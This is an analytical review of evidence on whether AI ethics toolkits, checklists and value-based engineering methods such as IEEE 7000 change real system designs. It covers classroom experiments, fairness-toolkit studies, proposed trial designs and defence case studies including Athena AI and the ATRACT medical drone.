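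Good classifiers can also fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of classifying 299 images without a miss. A team whose classifier fails will be tempted to retest it on another 299 images. Three attempts would give a classifier with a 1% miss rate a 14% chance of passing at least once, so the register should also record how many times the team ran the test.

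A pass would prove less than it seems to. The calculation assumes independent images, and 299 video frames of the same three ambulances are closer to three cases than to 299. If 270 of the images show red crosses and 29 show red crescents, a perfect result is still consistent with a miss rate of almost 10% on crescents. The condition about pixels makes the requirement testable, but it also excludes the hardest cases. An aircraft that always flew too high could miss every ambulance without breaking the requirement, so the team needs another requirement that ties altitude to the lens. The value at the top of the table also covered the many wounded people who travel in private cars with no symbol, but the second row leaves them out.

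A classifier can also avoid missing any medical symbols by flagging every vehicle as medical. The obvious fix is to limit false alarms, but engineers can usually reduce misses by letting the classifier flag doubtful cases, which causes more false alarms. If it wrongly flags a missile truck, soldiers may die while the operator hesitates. Ranking the wounded first doesn't settle how many false alarms the team should accept to avoid one miss, and taken literally it leads back to flagging everything. Whoever sets the threshold is trading one value against the other, even if the method discourages it. There is still a good case for delaying that trade-off, because a sharper camera can reduce both kinds of error, and a team that starts bargaining on the first day may never think of buying one.

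The 1% figure doesn't follow from the value or the norm. An aircraft that encounters 50 marked ambulances a year would miss about one every two years, while a fleet that encounters 5,000 would miss about 50 a year. Choosing the figure is a moral decision, though it looks like an engineering detail in the finished specification.

Proponents of the method accept that some harms can't be measured objectively. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of an elderly person who loses dignity when a care robot films them in an embarrassing moment. They recommend using stakeholders' own accounts to judge how well a system has turned out. For the drone, that could mean asking ambulance crews whether they have started to avoid certain roads. They also argue that engineers deserve to be called ethical if they sincerely try to build in good features and avoid harm, even when the system falls short. In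 their view, the features and the documented precautions prove this intent. That may be true, but good intent is a weak standard for a weapon, and a record of sincere precautions is very close to what critics mean by "only documentation".

### Experiments on planning

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) tested whether the three ethical questions change the ideas people come up with. Their participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on a food-delivery app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35, in 18 teams, on a telemedicine system.

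All the students did two planning tasks for the same product. After about six hours of lectures, they drew up a product roadmap, the usual industry plan of future features, by considering technological developments, competitors and users' needs. Several weeks later, after six hours of lectures on ethical theory, they answered the three ethical questions and derived product features from their answers. The researchers sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories, counting an idea only the first time a student raised it.

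| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.02 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.33 | 4.94 |
| Ideas linked to a value | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Classes of value covered (social, technical and so on) | 2.09 | 4.30 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The zero is the most striking result but probably the least informative, because the ethics task required students to write down harms, while the roadmap task focused on technology, the market and users. A fairer comparison would have been a roadmap task with one extra question about what could go wrong. Spiekermann and Winkler cite an earlier working paper on these studies for "10 times more value harm detection" than in ordinary development, but the published results don't support that ratio because their baseline is zero.

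The order of the tasks is another problem. Everyone did the ethics task second, when they had more training and already knew the product, so Bednar and Spiekermann urge caution about the statistical comparison. Their rule for repeated ideas partly guards against this problem and lowers the count for the ethics task, but it also removes the most obvious ideas from the second list, which probably inflates its originality score. The questions also drew out few ideas about the environment, which made up only 1.1% of the value ideas from the ethics task, although the students were planning an electronic toy and a delivery service.

 

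The gap in value ideas is probably too wide for these flaws to explain all of it. But the experiments measured ideas at the planning stage. Nobody built the teddy bear or had to choose which ideas to pay for. The results show that people recorded more ideas, which is level 1.

In a stricter test of a narrower question, Winkler randomly assigned 293 people to read one of five definitions: goals, needs, user requirements, "human values" from value sensitive design, or "material values" from IEEE 7000. They then spent an average of 4.9 minutes writing down what the developers of a navigation app should never forget. Coders turned the answers into requirements, and another 162 people rated the likely effects of those requirements on individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the technology itself.

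The IEEE 7000 wording led to fewer functional requirements than the goal wording (2.23 per person against 3.44) and to no clear ethical gain. The only significant difference in the effect ratings was a slightly lower economic score for human values, which could easily be chance given the number of comparisons. Winkler calls the results inconclusive, and he tested only the definitions, without the ethical questions or the rest of the method. Still, the results suggest that replacing the word "goal" with "value" on a form achieves little. If the Vienna students really did think more broadly, it was probably because of the questions and the hours they spent on them.

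### Cases outside the classroom

The Future Combat Air System is a European programme for a fighter aircraft and accompanying drones. A forum on the programme hosts a draft of Spiekermann and Winkler's 2020 paper on its website. This is a sign of interest in the method, but not evidence that anyone has used it on the aircraft, because the draft's case study is about the telemedicine start-up.

WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that the City of Vienna included IEEE 7000 in its 2023 strategy agenda, but doesn't name a city system that changed as a result. The city holds an IEEE certificate for AI ethics from a separate scheme called CertifAIEd. IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics* describes a trial of that scheme on software that sorts incoming customer requests. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award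 for Digital Humanism*, an Austrian certificate based on IEEE 7000 also exists, but it goes to people who have learned the method, not to products.

WU Vienna also reports that BMW and UNICEF "successfully tested" the standard, without saying what either changed. In an interview with Spiekermann, the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform said that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and that he would definitely use it again. This is the most direct claim of a design effect among these cases, but it is one person's estimate, given to the method's leading advocate, and it concerns how a team designs rather than the resulting system. Spiekermann and Winkler add that their case studies typically lead to a very different idea of the technology and often require a different architecture, but they don't compare an old specification with a new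 one.

The telemedicine start-up is the most informative case because the method met resistance there. Spiekermann and Winkler report that when a team applies the method after the business purpose is fixed, managers have limited willingness to change it. They recommend starting as early as possible and warn that applying the method to an existing system takes heavy investment. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues that voluntary frameworks such as IEEE 7000 offer rich design guidance but may be limited in addressing systemic risks because they are not enforceable. The start-up's managers had a long list of values and possible harms, but a voluntary standard did not oblige them to act on it.

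## What do experiments and evaluations show about toolkits?

Researchers have often evaluated ethics toolkits but have rarely checked whether a toolkit changed anything. Berman and colleagues reviewed 37 publications on 27 tools and found only four that dealt directly with effectiveness. Two of the four each studied the effectiveness of a workshop guide, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. In one of the remaining two, researchers credited a guide with "societal impact", and in the other they noted that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

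Four out of 37 isn't a reliable rate for the whole field, because Berman and colleagues picked the tools for variety from a longer list and could only read what developers had published. A company may have run a better test and kept it private.

The typical evaluation was small. One person worked alone with the tool, often on a public dataset, and then answered questions about it. In one case, participants played the leader of a team and reviewed a file that a team member had supposedly prepared. These settings don't resemble the later steps from principle to test, where an engineer has to persuade a manager to delay a release. A good laboratory result is evidence only that a tool can work in ideal conditions, which Berman and colleagues call efficacy.

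Evaluators also tended to favor tools that fit into the way people already worked, which is an odd standard for a toolkit meant to interrupt that work. A form that takes five minutes and annoys nobody will score well on usability, perhaps because it requires so little effort.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Berman and colleagues finished collecting tools in December 2022. Two larger reviews published since then show little sign that testing has caught up. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence of some kind of validation for 82 of 226 tools, or 36%. Their standard was low, since a hypothetical case study or a test of the tool's code counted as validation.

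The standard for calling a tool "validated" is low. One tool with that label is a fairness checklist from Microsoft, which is one of only two among the 82 that cover every stage of an AI system's life. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed it with practitioners, as they describe in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They left pilot studies with project teams for later, so we can't tell from the label whether the checklist changes a product.

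The other review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 studies of people in industry who work with AI, published up to August 2025. Researchers used interviews in 106 of them and controlled experiments in two, so little of this research could separate cause from coincidence. These figures are not a count of effectiveness trials, and they leave out experiments on students, such as Bednar and Spiekermann's planning tasks in Vienna.

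Use of toolkits seems to have grown faster than the evidence that they help. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many participants had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them. In recent ones, many already used such tools and had adapted them to their own work. Evaluations of some new toolkits still start with opinion surveys. The 30 designers who rated *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* highly had watched two walkthrough videos of it.

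### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

One of the few randomised experiments in this area tested a code of ethics, which is simpler than a toolkit. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to study the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body.

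Participants imagined joining a fictional company as its lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code of ethics was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. Both groups then responded to 11 short descriptions of dilemmas, each with two possible actions and an "unsure" option.

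McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who hadn't, among either students or professionals. In one vignette, the developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to work on it at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to do that, compared with six of the 56 who hadn't. Excluding the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the project description didn't change the results.

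The experiment can rule out a dramatic effect, but it was too small to rule out a smaller, useful one. If half of the control group would choose the better action, groups of 49 and 56 people would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was at least about 26 percentage points. Correcting for 11 separate tests would lower that chance. A code that improved one decision in ten would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably have missed the improvement. The control group had also just read about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared two kinds of ethical reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies in other fields that did find fewer unethical choices when people had a code.

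Even a clear finding that a code of ethics had no effect would be weak evidence about the effect of a risk register, because a register requires people to list the ways a particular drone could fail and a code doesn't.

A side result may be more useful to toolkit designers. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an official test and cut pollution only during the test. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had said they would build the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to do so (p = 0.013). The study didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more cautious people. Still, it would be easy to test whether a defence checklist works better when it includes an account of a real attack on a hospital.

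### What happens when people use a fairness toolkit?

A fairness toolkit is software that measures how differently a model treats groups of people and offers ways to reduce the difference. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) watched 30 machine-learning practitioners work on a model with one of two popular toolkits, FairLearn or IBM's AIF360. The practitioners were given realistic hospital and insurance data, and their first task was to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

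Only ten of the 30 participants, who had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness, worked both with and without a toolkit. They did the hospital task, took a tutorial on one toolkit, and then did a similar task about predicting the use of medical services. The other 20 already knew a toolkit and did only the hospital task, with that toolkit loaded.

Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers didn't naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed who might suffer from the model's mistakes, compared fairness measures with one another and with accuracy, and began to suggest remedies. This is a clear gain at level 1 and the beginnings of level 2, though nobody deployed a model.

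The toolkit may not account for all of the improvement. The newcomers always did the toolkit task second, after an interviewer had asked them about harms they had missed in the first task. One participant said that the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had. A comparison group that was asked the same questions but did not use the software would have helped to separate the effect of the toolkit from that of the discussion.

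Critics often worry that fairness toolkits draw attention away from harms that no fairness measure covers. For a hospital model, these include poor working conditions for data labelers, the energy used in training, and the possibility that the hospital shouldn't use such a model at all. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits made practitioners consider these harms more or less, but their study had 30 participants and no random assignment, so it can't rule out an effect in either direction.

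The toolkits could narrow people's idea of fairness. Twelve of the 30 participants ran every fairness measure on offer without asking what each one meant, and declared the model satisfactory once certain numbers, often picked arbitrarily, came out right. These twelve included six of the 10 newcomers, four of the nine people with more experience, and two of the 11 most experienced.

A team could easily make the same mistake with the surveillance drone. Suppose the team found that the classifier misses 30% of red crosses and 30% of red crescents. It could correctly report that the system treats the two symbols equally, even though the system would fail to recognise almost a third of the marked ambulances.

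Experienced participants seemed to use fairness measures more thoughtfully, but how participants had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. All ten who had discussed it with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case. Among those who had learned mainly from the code, half looked at every measure without reflecting on its meaning. These groups were small and were not randomly assigned, and people who seek out such discussions may be more critical to begin with. If the pattern is real, though, a ministry that buys a toolkit would be wrong to save money by skipping the training.

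### A checklist designed with its users

Madaio and colleagues worried that people misuse or ignore checklists that others write for them, so they worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first in interviews and then in two rounds of workshops. Participants stuck notes on a draft checklist, marked the items their teams would find easy or hard, and reacted to storyboards of how a team might use the checklist.

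The practitioners wanted protection for the person who raises a problem, which most written checklists don't provide. Fairness work in their companies depended on a few committed individuals, who risked a reputation for slowing everyone down. If a process required questions about fairness, asking them would no longer look like troublemaking. One participant had seen this happen with accessibility, where teams once shipped products despite known problems and now "definitely block shipping". This is one person's recollection, but a form could plausibly produce a level 3 effect this way.

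Timing also mattered. Madaio and colleagues arranged their items by stage of development, from envisioning a system to maintaining it after launch, and looked for points where teams already paused their work. They kept some items that participants expected to struggle with, such as consulting the people a system affects and monitoring its fairness after release.

The checklist also leaves out numerical thresholds because some participants feared that teams would game any fixed number. It tells a team to "define fairness criteria" without specifying them. Value-based engineering does ask for thresholds, but a team can meet them by excluding the hardest cases. A team that only has to discuss its criteria, however, can do so sincerely and still change nothing. Defence projects probably need both, starting with the discussion, because someone has to decide what a threshold should protect before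 an engineer can set it.

All of this is evidence about what practitioners want and expect, and they could be wrong about what would work.

### What surgery and aviation can teach

Checklists have been used for much longer in hospitals and cockpits, and researchers have studied them extensively there. Madaio and colleagues report that checklists had early successes in medicine, and that many later studies showed how much depends on implementation. Some surgeons initially refused to use them. In a 2012 systematic review of surgical checklists, Borchard and colleagues found that it was critical to fit the list to people's roles and to give staff some power during its introduction. When hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

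That last finding suggests how a checklist can work even when everybody already knows what is on it. A nurse may notice a problem without the list, but the list adds a moment when she is expected to speak, much like the protection the technology workers wanted. A hospital that orders staff to complete the form but lets the surgeon ignore the answers gets the paperwork without this benefit. The World Health Organization published its 19-item surgical checklist with a larger packet of guidance on how to introduce it.

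Aviation shows that a checklist can fail even when it is mandatory and familiar. After several airline crashes in the 1980s involving misused checklists, researchers studied how crews used them. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or bundled several together, and so missed critical actions. The researchers recommended adapting the list to each airline and setting a protocol for its use, such as having the co-pilot read each item aloud and the pilot confirm it.

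There is a similar risk with defence toolkits. A drone team that has just finished a safety assessment may assume the ethics form repeats the same questions and copy over its old answers. It would then give the least thought to the few questions the safety assessment didn't cover, such as who is accountable for a wrong label.

The comparison with surgery has other limits. A surgical team repeats similar procedures and usually knows in advance what the right action is. When it confirms that it has the right patient, nobody disputes what "right" means. A hospital can also count deaths and complications within weeks. A development team may not know what ethical risk it is looking for, and its members may disagree about whether they have found it. The harm can come years later, to people who don't appear in any of the programme's records. If an operator relies on a wrong label and orders an attack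 on an ambulance, the development team may never hear about it.

Madaio and colleagues therefore prefer a comparison with structural engineering, where checklists make sure that the people working on a building have met and discussed risks that nobody could list beforehand. The best evidence on checklists comes from the fields least like ethics work. Structural engineering is more like ethics work, but researchers have mostly studied its checklists in simulations, partly because buildings take so long to finish and procedures seldom repeat.

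Some items in a defence toolkit still resemble those on a surgical checklist. For example, "Has anyone tested the classifier on red crescents as well as red crosses?" has a known right answer, and a busy team could easily forget to ask it. The evidence from medicine gives most reason for optimism about items like this.

### What would a convincing trial look like?

Berman and colleagues recommend starting with a theory of change, a chain of "if" statements that leads from using the tool to the result it promises. For the drone, the first link might be "if the team answers the question about failures, it will record the danger of dust," and the last might be "if the team changes the training images, the drone will make fewer mistakes." Researchers who measured only the last link couldn't explain a failure, and measuring only the first would repeat the experiments that measured only ideas.

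One practical experiment would give many engineering teams the same brief for an unclassified drone, with several ethical problems hidden in it. An ordinary safety review should catch some of these problems and probably miss others. The organisers would randomly assign each team to use the toolkit or to spend the same time on an ordinary hazard review. Without the hazard-review group, any gain could come from a few extra hours of thought.

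| Level of effect | What the trial would measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Recorded | How many of the hidden problems the team writes down |
| 2. Assigned | How many become a requirement with a limit and a named owner |
| 3. Built in | What the team changes or drops, as judged by engineers who don't know which teams had the toolkit |
| 4. Confirmed | How the finished design performs on tests that the team has never seen, such as marked ambulances in dust |

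The trial should also record costs and side effects, such as false alarms. Berman and colleagues want people a system could harm to help decide what counts as success, so ambulance crews might help choose the tests. Publishing the measures in advance would stop the organisers from picking whichever one looked best.

Even a large effect would take many teams to detect. Suppose 30% of teams without the toolkit make at least one ethical improvement that passes testing, and the toolkit raises this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need 93 teams in each group, or 186 in total. They could use fewer teams if they scored each design on a scale, but five or six would still be too few.

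No ministry is likely to have 186 comparable weapons programmes. Each programme takes years, during which its requirements, staff and suppliers change, and the toolkit may change too. Engineers who move between projects take what they learned from the toolkit with them, which makes the groups harder to compare. Secrecy would keep outside researchers from checking the results. A ministry that believes its review prevents unlawful deaths would also find it hard to justify ethically withholding that review from half of its weapons. In Britain, the directive already requires an ethical risk assessment for every AI project within its scope, so a control group without one would break the rules.

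The exercise with the unclassified drone avoids most of these obstacles, but it is artificial. Its teams would have no real customer, budget or deadline, which are the pressures most likely to keep a finding from moving from level 2 to level 3. Success would show that the toolkit can work, but failure under such easy conditions would be a strong reason to doubt that it would work on a real programme.

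A ministry could also compare two versions of its form, which would let every project still get a review. Half of its projects might get the usual risk register, and the other half a register with an extra column for a post-test score. A year later, the organisers would count how many risks in each group had test results. The comparison would cost very little and would show whether the column leads to more testing, though not whether ethics toolkits work in general.

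## Have toolkits changed any defence system?

No ministry appears to have run a controlled trial of an ethics toolkit, so the best evidence from defence comes from teams that used one and wrote about it. Five accounts give enough detail to assess: two from Australia, two from Britain and one from the United States. Two report changes to an actual system, one a targeting aid called Athena AI and the other a medical drone called ATRACT, but neither shows convincingly that the toolkit caused them. People who took part in the work wrote all five accounts.

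### Athena AI

Athena AI is software that helps soldiers judge whether they may attack a target. Its classifier looks for protected symbols, civilians, and signs of surrender or injury, and warns the operator about people and objects that nobody may target. A small Australian company of the same name built it in a government-funded project that began in 2018.

The main account is a later article by Devitt and colleagues, with Tara Roberson as lead author. One of its six authors, Stephen Bornstein, co-founded the company. Four others worked at Trusted Autonomous Systems, the research centre that helped design the software's legal and ethical side, and two of those four had also co-written the Australian method.

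A former military legal officer first gave the team examples of hard decisions made on limited intelligence, which the team used to plan the user interface and the rules behind it. In workshops, philosophers, lawyers and human factors experts then considered how the laws of war might be expressed in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months, taking into account the classifier's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers.

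A worksheet called the Data Ethics Canvas supplied risks for the project's risk matrix. At every milestone, the team checks whether it has mitigated each risk, has closed it through a design choice, or still needs to watch it.

Devitt and colleagues report several changes that would count as level 3. The team added to the AI's training to reduce ethical risk and set up a system for dividing the data between training and validation. The team can also trace every neural network to the data and settings that produced it. Operators can see how confident the AI is and how likely a blast is to cause damage.

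The article doesn't report what the team added to the training, which risk prompted the addition, or how the classifier performed before and after. Without those details, people outside the project can't trace any risk from the matrix to a change in the software. Some of the changes are also ordinary good practice, since machine-learning engineers normally keep validation data separate from training data even without an ethics toolkit.

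The bigger problem with crediting the workshops is that the company set out to build a product that helps armed forces obey the law. Athena would have had to recognise a red cross without any workshops. The project treated "improved ethical decision making" as a core measure of technical performance from the start. The workshops could still have improved important details, such as what the operator sees when a fighter starts to surrender, but the article gives no example.

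Athena is also an awkward test of the Australian method. The project held its workshops in 2019, and some of its practices then became tools in the published method, so those tools would naturally suit its team.

The closest thing to level 4 evidence is a claim by Bornstein in *Eyes at the Edge*, an Inside Unmanned Systems interview about the company's sale to the American firm SightLine. He says that Australian government scientists assessed Athena in an exercise with the soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground. By his account, civilians and protected people changed roles during the exercise, and the soldiers made faster and more lawful decisions with Athena. This is a sensible way to test such a product, but Bornstein gave no figures, and the government doesn't seem to have published any. Even a good result would show only that Athena helps soldiers. To learn whether the ethics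 work improved Athena, the scientists would have needed to compare it with a version built without that work.

Companies have since found other uses for Athena's technology. Red Cat (2023), an American drone company, announced that it had licensed the technology for a military drone that can identify weapons at night and support strikes close to friendly troops. The manufacturer Skyborne presents Athena on a small armed drone as a way to shorten the time between spotting a target and acting on it. These uses may be lawful, and locating friendly troops can save their lives, but both uses are very different from warning an operator about an ambulance.

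Red Cat advertises new target-detection algorithms in as little as 72 hours, so a customer could in theory receive dozens between two six-monthly reviews of the 70-page framework. The developer can still set requirements that each network has to pass, but the reviews are too infrequent to catch a bad update before customers receive it. Devitt and colleagues list a wider range of applications among the benefits of the project's ethical and legal records, which suggests that good records can help a company expand a system's use as well as restrain it.

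### A command-and-control system that nobody was building

In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) describe what they call the first formal application of the Australian method. They applied it to tactical command-and-control software that lets one person direct many uncrewed vehicles.

The study used Allied IMPACT as its model, a research system that Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States developed together. In a 2018 exercise, a single operator used it to manage 17 vehicles, a job that would normally take about 68 people. Nobody intended to deploy Allied IMPACT, so the study considered an imagined successor that might also monitor the operator's voice and eye movements for signs of overload, and hold back less urgent information when the operator was struggling.

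The study had the equivalent of one full-time worker for three months. The researchers read documents, watched a demonstration and interviewed six experts, two of whom had also co-written the study. They assessed the imagined system on all 20 of the method's topics and wrote seven scenarios about the risks that seemed most serious, including flawed data and conflicting information.

They also found that if the software hides a message from an overloaded operator and the message turns out to have been vital, it may be unfair to hold the operator responsible for the result. The same problem arises when the software offers a fixed menu of plans and the operator can see a better one that isn't on it.

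The most interesting advice is that a slower or less accurate algorithm may be better for the person using it if it is closer to how people are supposed to make the decision. For example, a complicated optimiser might get 17 vehicles to their destinations a few minutes sooner, but an operator could more easily spot a mistake in a simple rule such as "send the nearest one". Engineers who measure only speed and accuracy would probably reject the simple rule. Because an ordinary design review might miss this finding, it is better evidence for the toolkit's value than another warning about biased data.

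This is still only a level 1 finding. The researchers used parts of the method's checklist but not its risk matrix, so their recommendations have no owners or due dates. They advised the defence organisation to develop policies on accountability, training and data, but acknowledged that such policies might already exist, since they lacked the resources to check properly. Developers had no product to change. It is unclear whether anyone later adopted the advice about algorithms. Good evidence of adoption would be a design note from a later project that refers to the study and records a decision to reject a faster planner.

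Allied IMPACT already had safeguards. One module took operators through nine steps, based on the laws of war, before they could release a weapon. Another checked proposed plans against operational policies, such as rules for keeping aircraft apart. Engineers had built both by the 2018 exercise, about two years before anyone applied the Australian method to the system. A similar feature in a later system would be weak evidence that the toolkit changed the design, since engineers had already thought of it.

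Gaetjens and colleagues found the method comprehensive but laborious. Few projects could spare someone for three months to work through everything. They recommended a guidebook, clearer definitions, and a quick rating of each topic from 1 to 3 that would let teams focus on the serious risks.

### The Pentagon's prototypes

The Defense Innovation Unit asked for much less time when 11 technology vendors tried its worksheets in 2022. It estimates that each of the three worksheets takes two to six hours, so a typical project might need 6 to 18 hours, though a risky one could need far more.

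The first answers from several vendors were too short for officials to tell whether the project followed the guidelines. One vendor didn't want to explain how it checked for unintended bias, in case it revealed commercial secrets. The unit resolved the dispute by promising confidentiality and accepting a description of the vendor's metrics instead of its source code. Officials did at least learn something new about the product, but the unit's review doesn't name any prototype that changed because of a worksheet or that the unit stopped.

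The unit explicitly sets the bar at level 1. It counts a process as successful if a team has "surfaced and documented" its issues, even if it hasn't resolved them. There is a good argument for this, since vendors are more likely to admit that a classifier fails in fog if they can't lose the contract for saying so, and an official can't ask for a fix to a problem that nobody has mentioned. But the argument works only if someone later checks on the fix, and the unit found that monitoring after deployment needed to improve. Defence customers rarely set money aside for it, and many relied on vendors to monitor themselves. To the unit's knowledge, nobody in the American defence establishment had yet audited a deployed AI system.

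Companies with a solid grasp of the guidelines also tended to do better overall. This could mean that ethics work improves engineering, but it is at least as likely that good engineers are also better at filling in the forms. The Defense Innovation Unit leans towards the second explanation. It recommends that officials choosing between bids treat a company's responsible AI strategy as a sign of its general technical competence. If they followed that advice, a toolkit could change which system the military buys without changing the design of any competing product. This effect falls outside the four levels, which only cover what happens to a finding within a single project.

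### Harms workshops in Britain

Kainos, an IT company, ran ethics and harm workshops with Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, as part of a programme of rapid AI experiments. Its account appeared on the UK government's website in September 2024. Data scientists, engineers, testers and user researchers met with military experts at the start of a project. A data ethicist guided them as they listed the proposed system's benefits and harms and ways to reduce the harms. The team reviewed the list and added selected mitigations to the project plan, which is level 2. It held further workshops as it learned more about the system.

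Some of the mitigations were documents, such as model cards, which summarise what a model is for and how well it works, and plain-language explanations of the data. These can help an operator decide when to trust the system, but they leave the model unchanged. Other results come closer to level 3. The workshops influenced how teams tested their systems and when a human entered the process. Ethicists and data scientists also examined data sources together to reduce bias.

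Kainos names no system and describes no design before and after a workshop. It also doesn't say how many mitigations teams rejected, or why. This matters because a team that selects only the easiest mitigations can truthfully report that its workshop informed the design. The company acknowledges one practical limit, that teams must revisit the work whenever someone finds a new use for the system or builds it into a larger one.

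### ATRACT, a drone for medics

ATRACT is a British university project to develop a drone that helps medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. It is the most useful of the five cases for an outsider, because the team has published both its ethics checklist and a technical description of what it built.

*ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, has eight sections. Five cover the UK Ministry of Defence's AI principles, and the other three cover doing good, avoiding harm and justice, which come from medical ethics. Some items are quite specific: the drone must not have a lethal mode, medics must be able to override its advice, and the team should record false positives and false negatives. Developers write detailed answers and then fill in a summary table with "yes", "no", "partial" or "not applicable". The table shows whether they have completed each section,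 so a team could mark the bias section "yes" after writing that it has not yet tested for bias.

*An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that ethical principles shaped the design from the beginning. Readers can check parts of that claim against the technical paper, *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026).

The clearest effect is on the data. The team filmed healthy school cadets instead of wounded soldiers. The cadets gave written consent and acted out injuries while wearing sensors. Their pulse and breathing readings were healthy, so the team altered some of them using a generative model it had trained on public records from more than 90 intensive care patients. Ethical concerns therefore helped determine the system's training data, which is a level 3 effect. However, the checklist may not have caused this. University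 researchers normally need consent and ethical approval to film people, and collecting sensor data from real casualties would have been extremely difficult.

This choice made the system harder to validate. A teenager holding his arm is a poor substitute for a soldier bleeding to death, so nobody yet knows how well the software would recognise the soldier. The checklist includes both consent and reliability, which conflict in this case.

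The evidence on bias is thinner. Lee and colleagues say that the team tried to include men and women, different ages and a wide range of skin tones in its training images. Ahmad and colleagues describe the people they recorded as young, healthy cadets, and report no accuracy figures by sex, age or skin tone in their main results. The two papers may describe different sets of images. Either way, the project has not yet shown that the drone works equally well for everyone it might find.

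The headline accuracy of 85.7% seems to come from a test on only about seven clips. It equals six out of seven, and every other figure in the main comparison of models is also a whole number of sevenths (57.1% is four and 71.4% is five). If so, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to more than 99%, and one more mistake would have lowered the result to 71.4%. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that ATRACT is still limited for battlefield use. They report no trials with medics, so the evidence does not reach level 4.

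Lee and colleagues worry, with good reason, that someone could turn a medical drone into a surveillance or targeting tool. They say the ministry's principles influenced the drone's design, including through safeguards against such repurposing. The technical paper describes no such safeguard in the software. It does describe a detector the team trained to find soldiers from the air, and that detector would presumably find healthy soldiers as easily as wounded ones. A lock that kept the detector from running outside a medical mission would be a much stronger level 3 effect than a statement of acceptable uses.

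Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics, co-wrote the checklist and both papers. He was also a member of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel when he presented ATRACT to it, according to the panel's minutes (MOD 2024). These roles don't make the account wrong, and publishing the checklist in full helped outside readers. The team has promised another paper that will assess the checklist after the prototype has been tested. That paper could be valuable, especially if it identifies items that made no difference.

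### What the teams had in common

The cases share some features that might help a finding to reach the design.

| Case | When ethics work began | Who supplied the expertise | Did findings have a named owner? | Highest level reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athena AI | At the start of the project | Philosophers, ethicists and lawyers | Yes, in the risk matrix | 3, plus a claim of 4 for the whole product |
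| Command-and-control study | Before a deployable system existed | A co-author of the method | No | 1 |
| Pentagon prototypes | At the planning stage | A team of technical and ethics experts | Often a technical expert | 1 |
| Kainos and Dstl | At the start of delivery | A data ethicist | Not stated | 2, possibly 3 |
| ATRACT | At the start of the project | A professor of applied ethics | No column for one in the summary table | 3, for data collection |

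Starting early is useful because changing a plan costs less than changing a finished drone. But these cases can't show how much it matters, because every team started early.

Access to experts is just as common, which makes it hard to tell what the toolkits contributed. Perhaps an ethicist who attends design meetings would have the same effect without any form. There is a hint of this in the Balayn study of fairness toolkits, where one participant credited the discussion with changing their perspective more than the software had. A ministry could test this by giving some projects an ethicist and others an ethicist plus a toolkit. The result would matter for budgets because copying a form costs almost nothing, while the Defense Innovation Unit found the demand for expert staff considerable even after trying to keep its guidelines light.

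Responsibility for the ethics work varies more. The Defense Innovation Unit found that projects tended to go best when a technical expert took charge of it, with help from others. In Britain, Dstl's new risk toolkit includes a log of risks and mitigations. MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record a debate, held when Dstl presented the toolkit, about whether a whole team or one individual should keep the log up to date. An individual seems the better choice, because everyone on a team can assume that somebody else has made the entry.

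### The cases nobody publishes

Teams choose whether to write about their own projects, and they have more reason to when the projects go well. Suppose 100 defence projects use a toolkit and it changes the design of 10. If five of those 10 teams publish, but only two of the other 90 do, the public will see seven cases, five of them successes. The toolkit would appear to work 71% of the time when the true figure is 10%.

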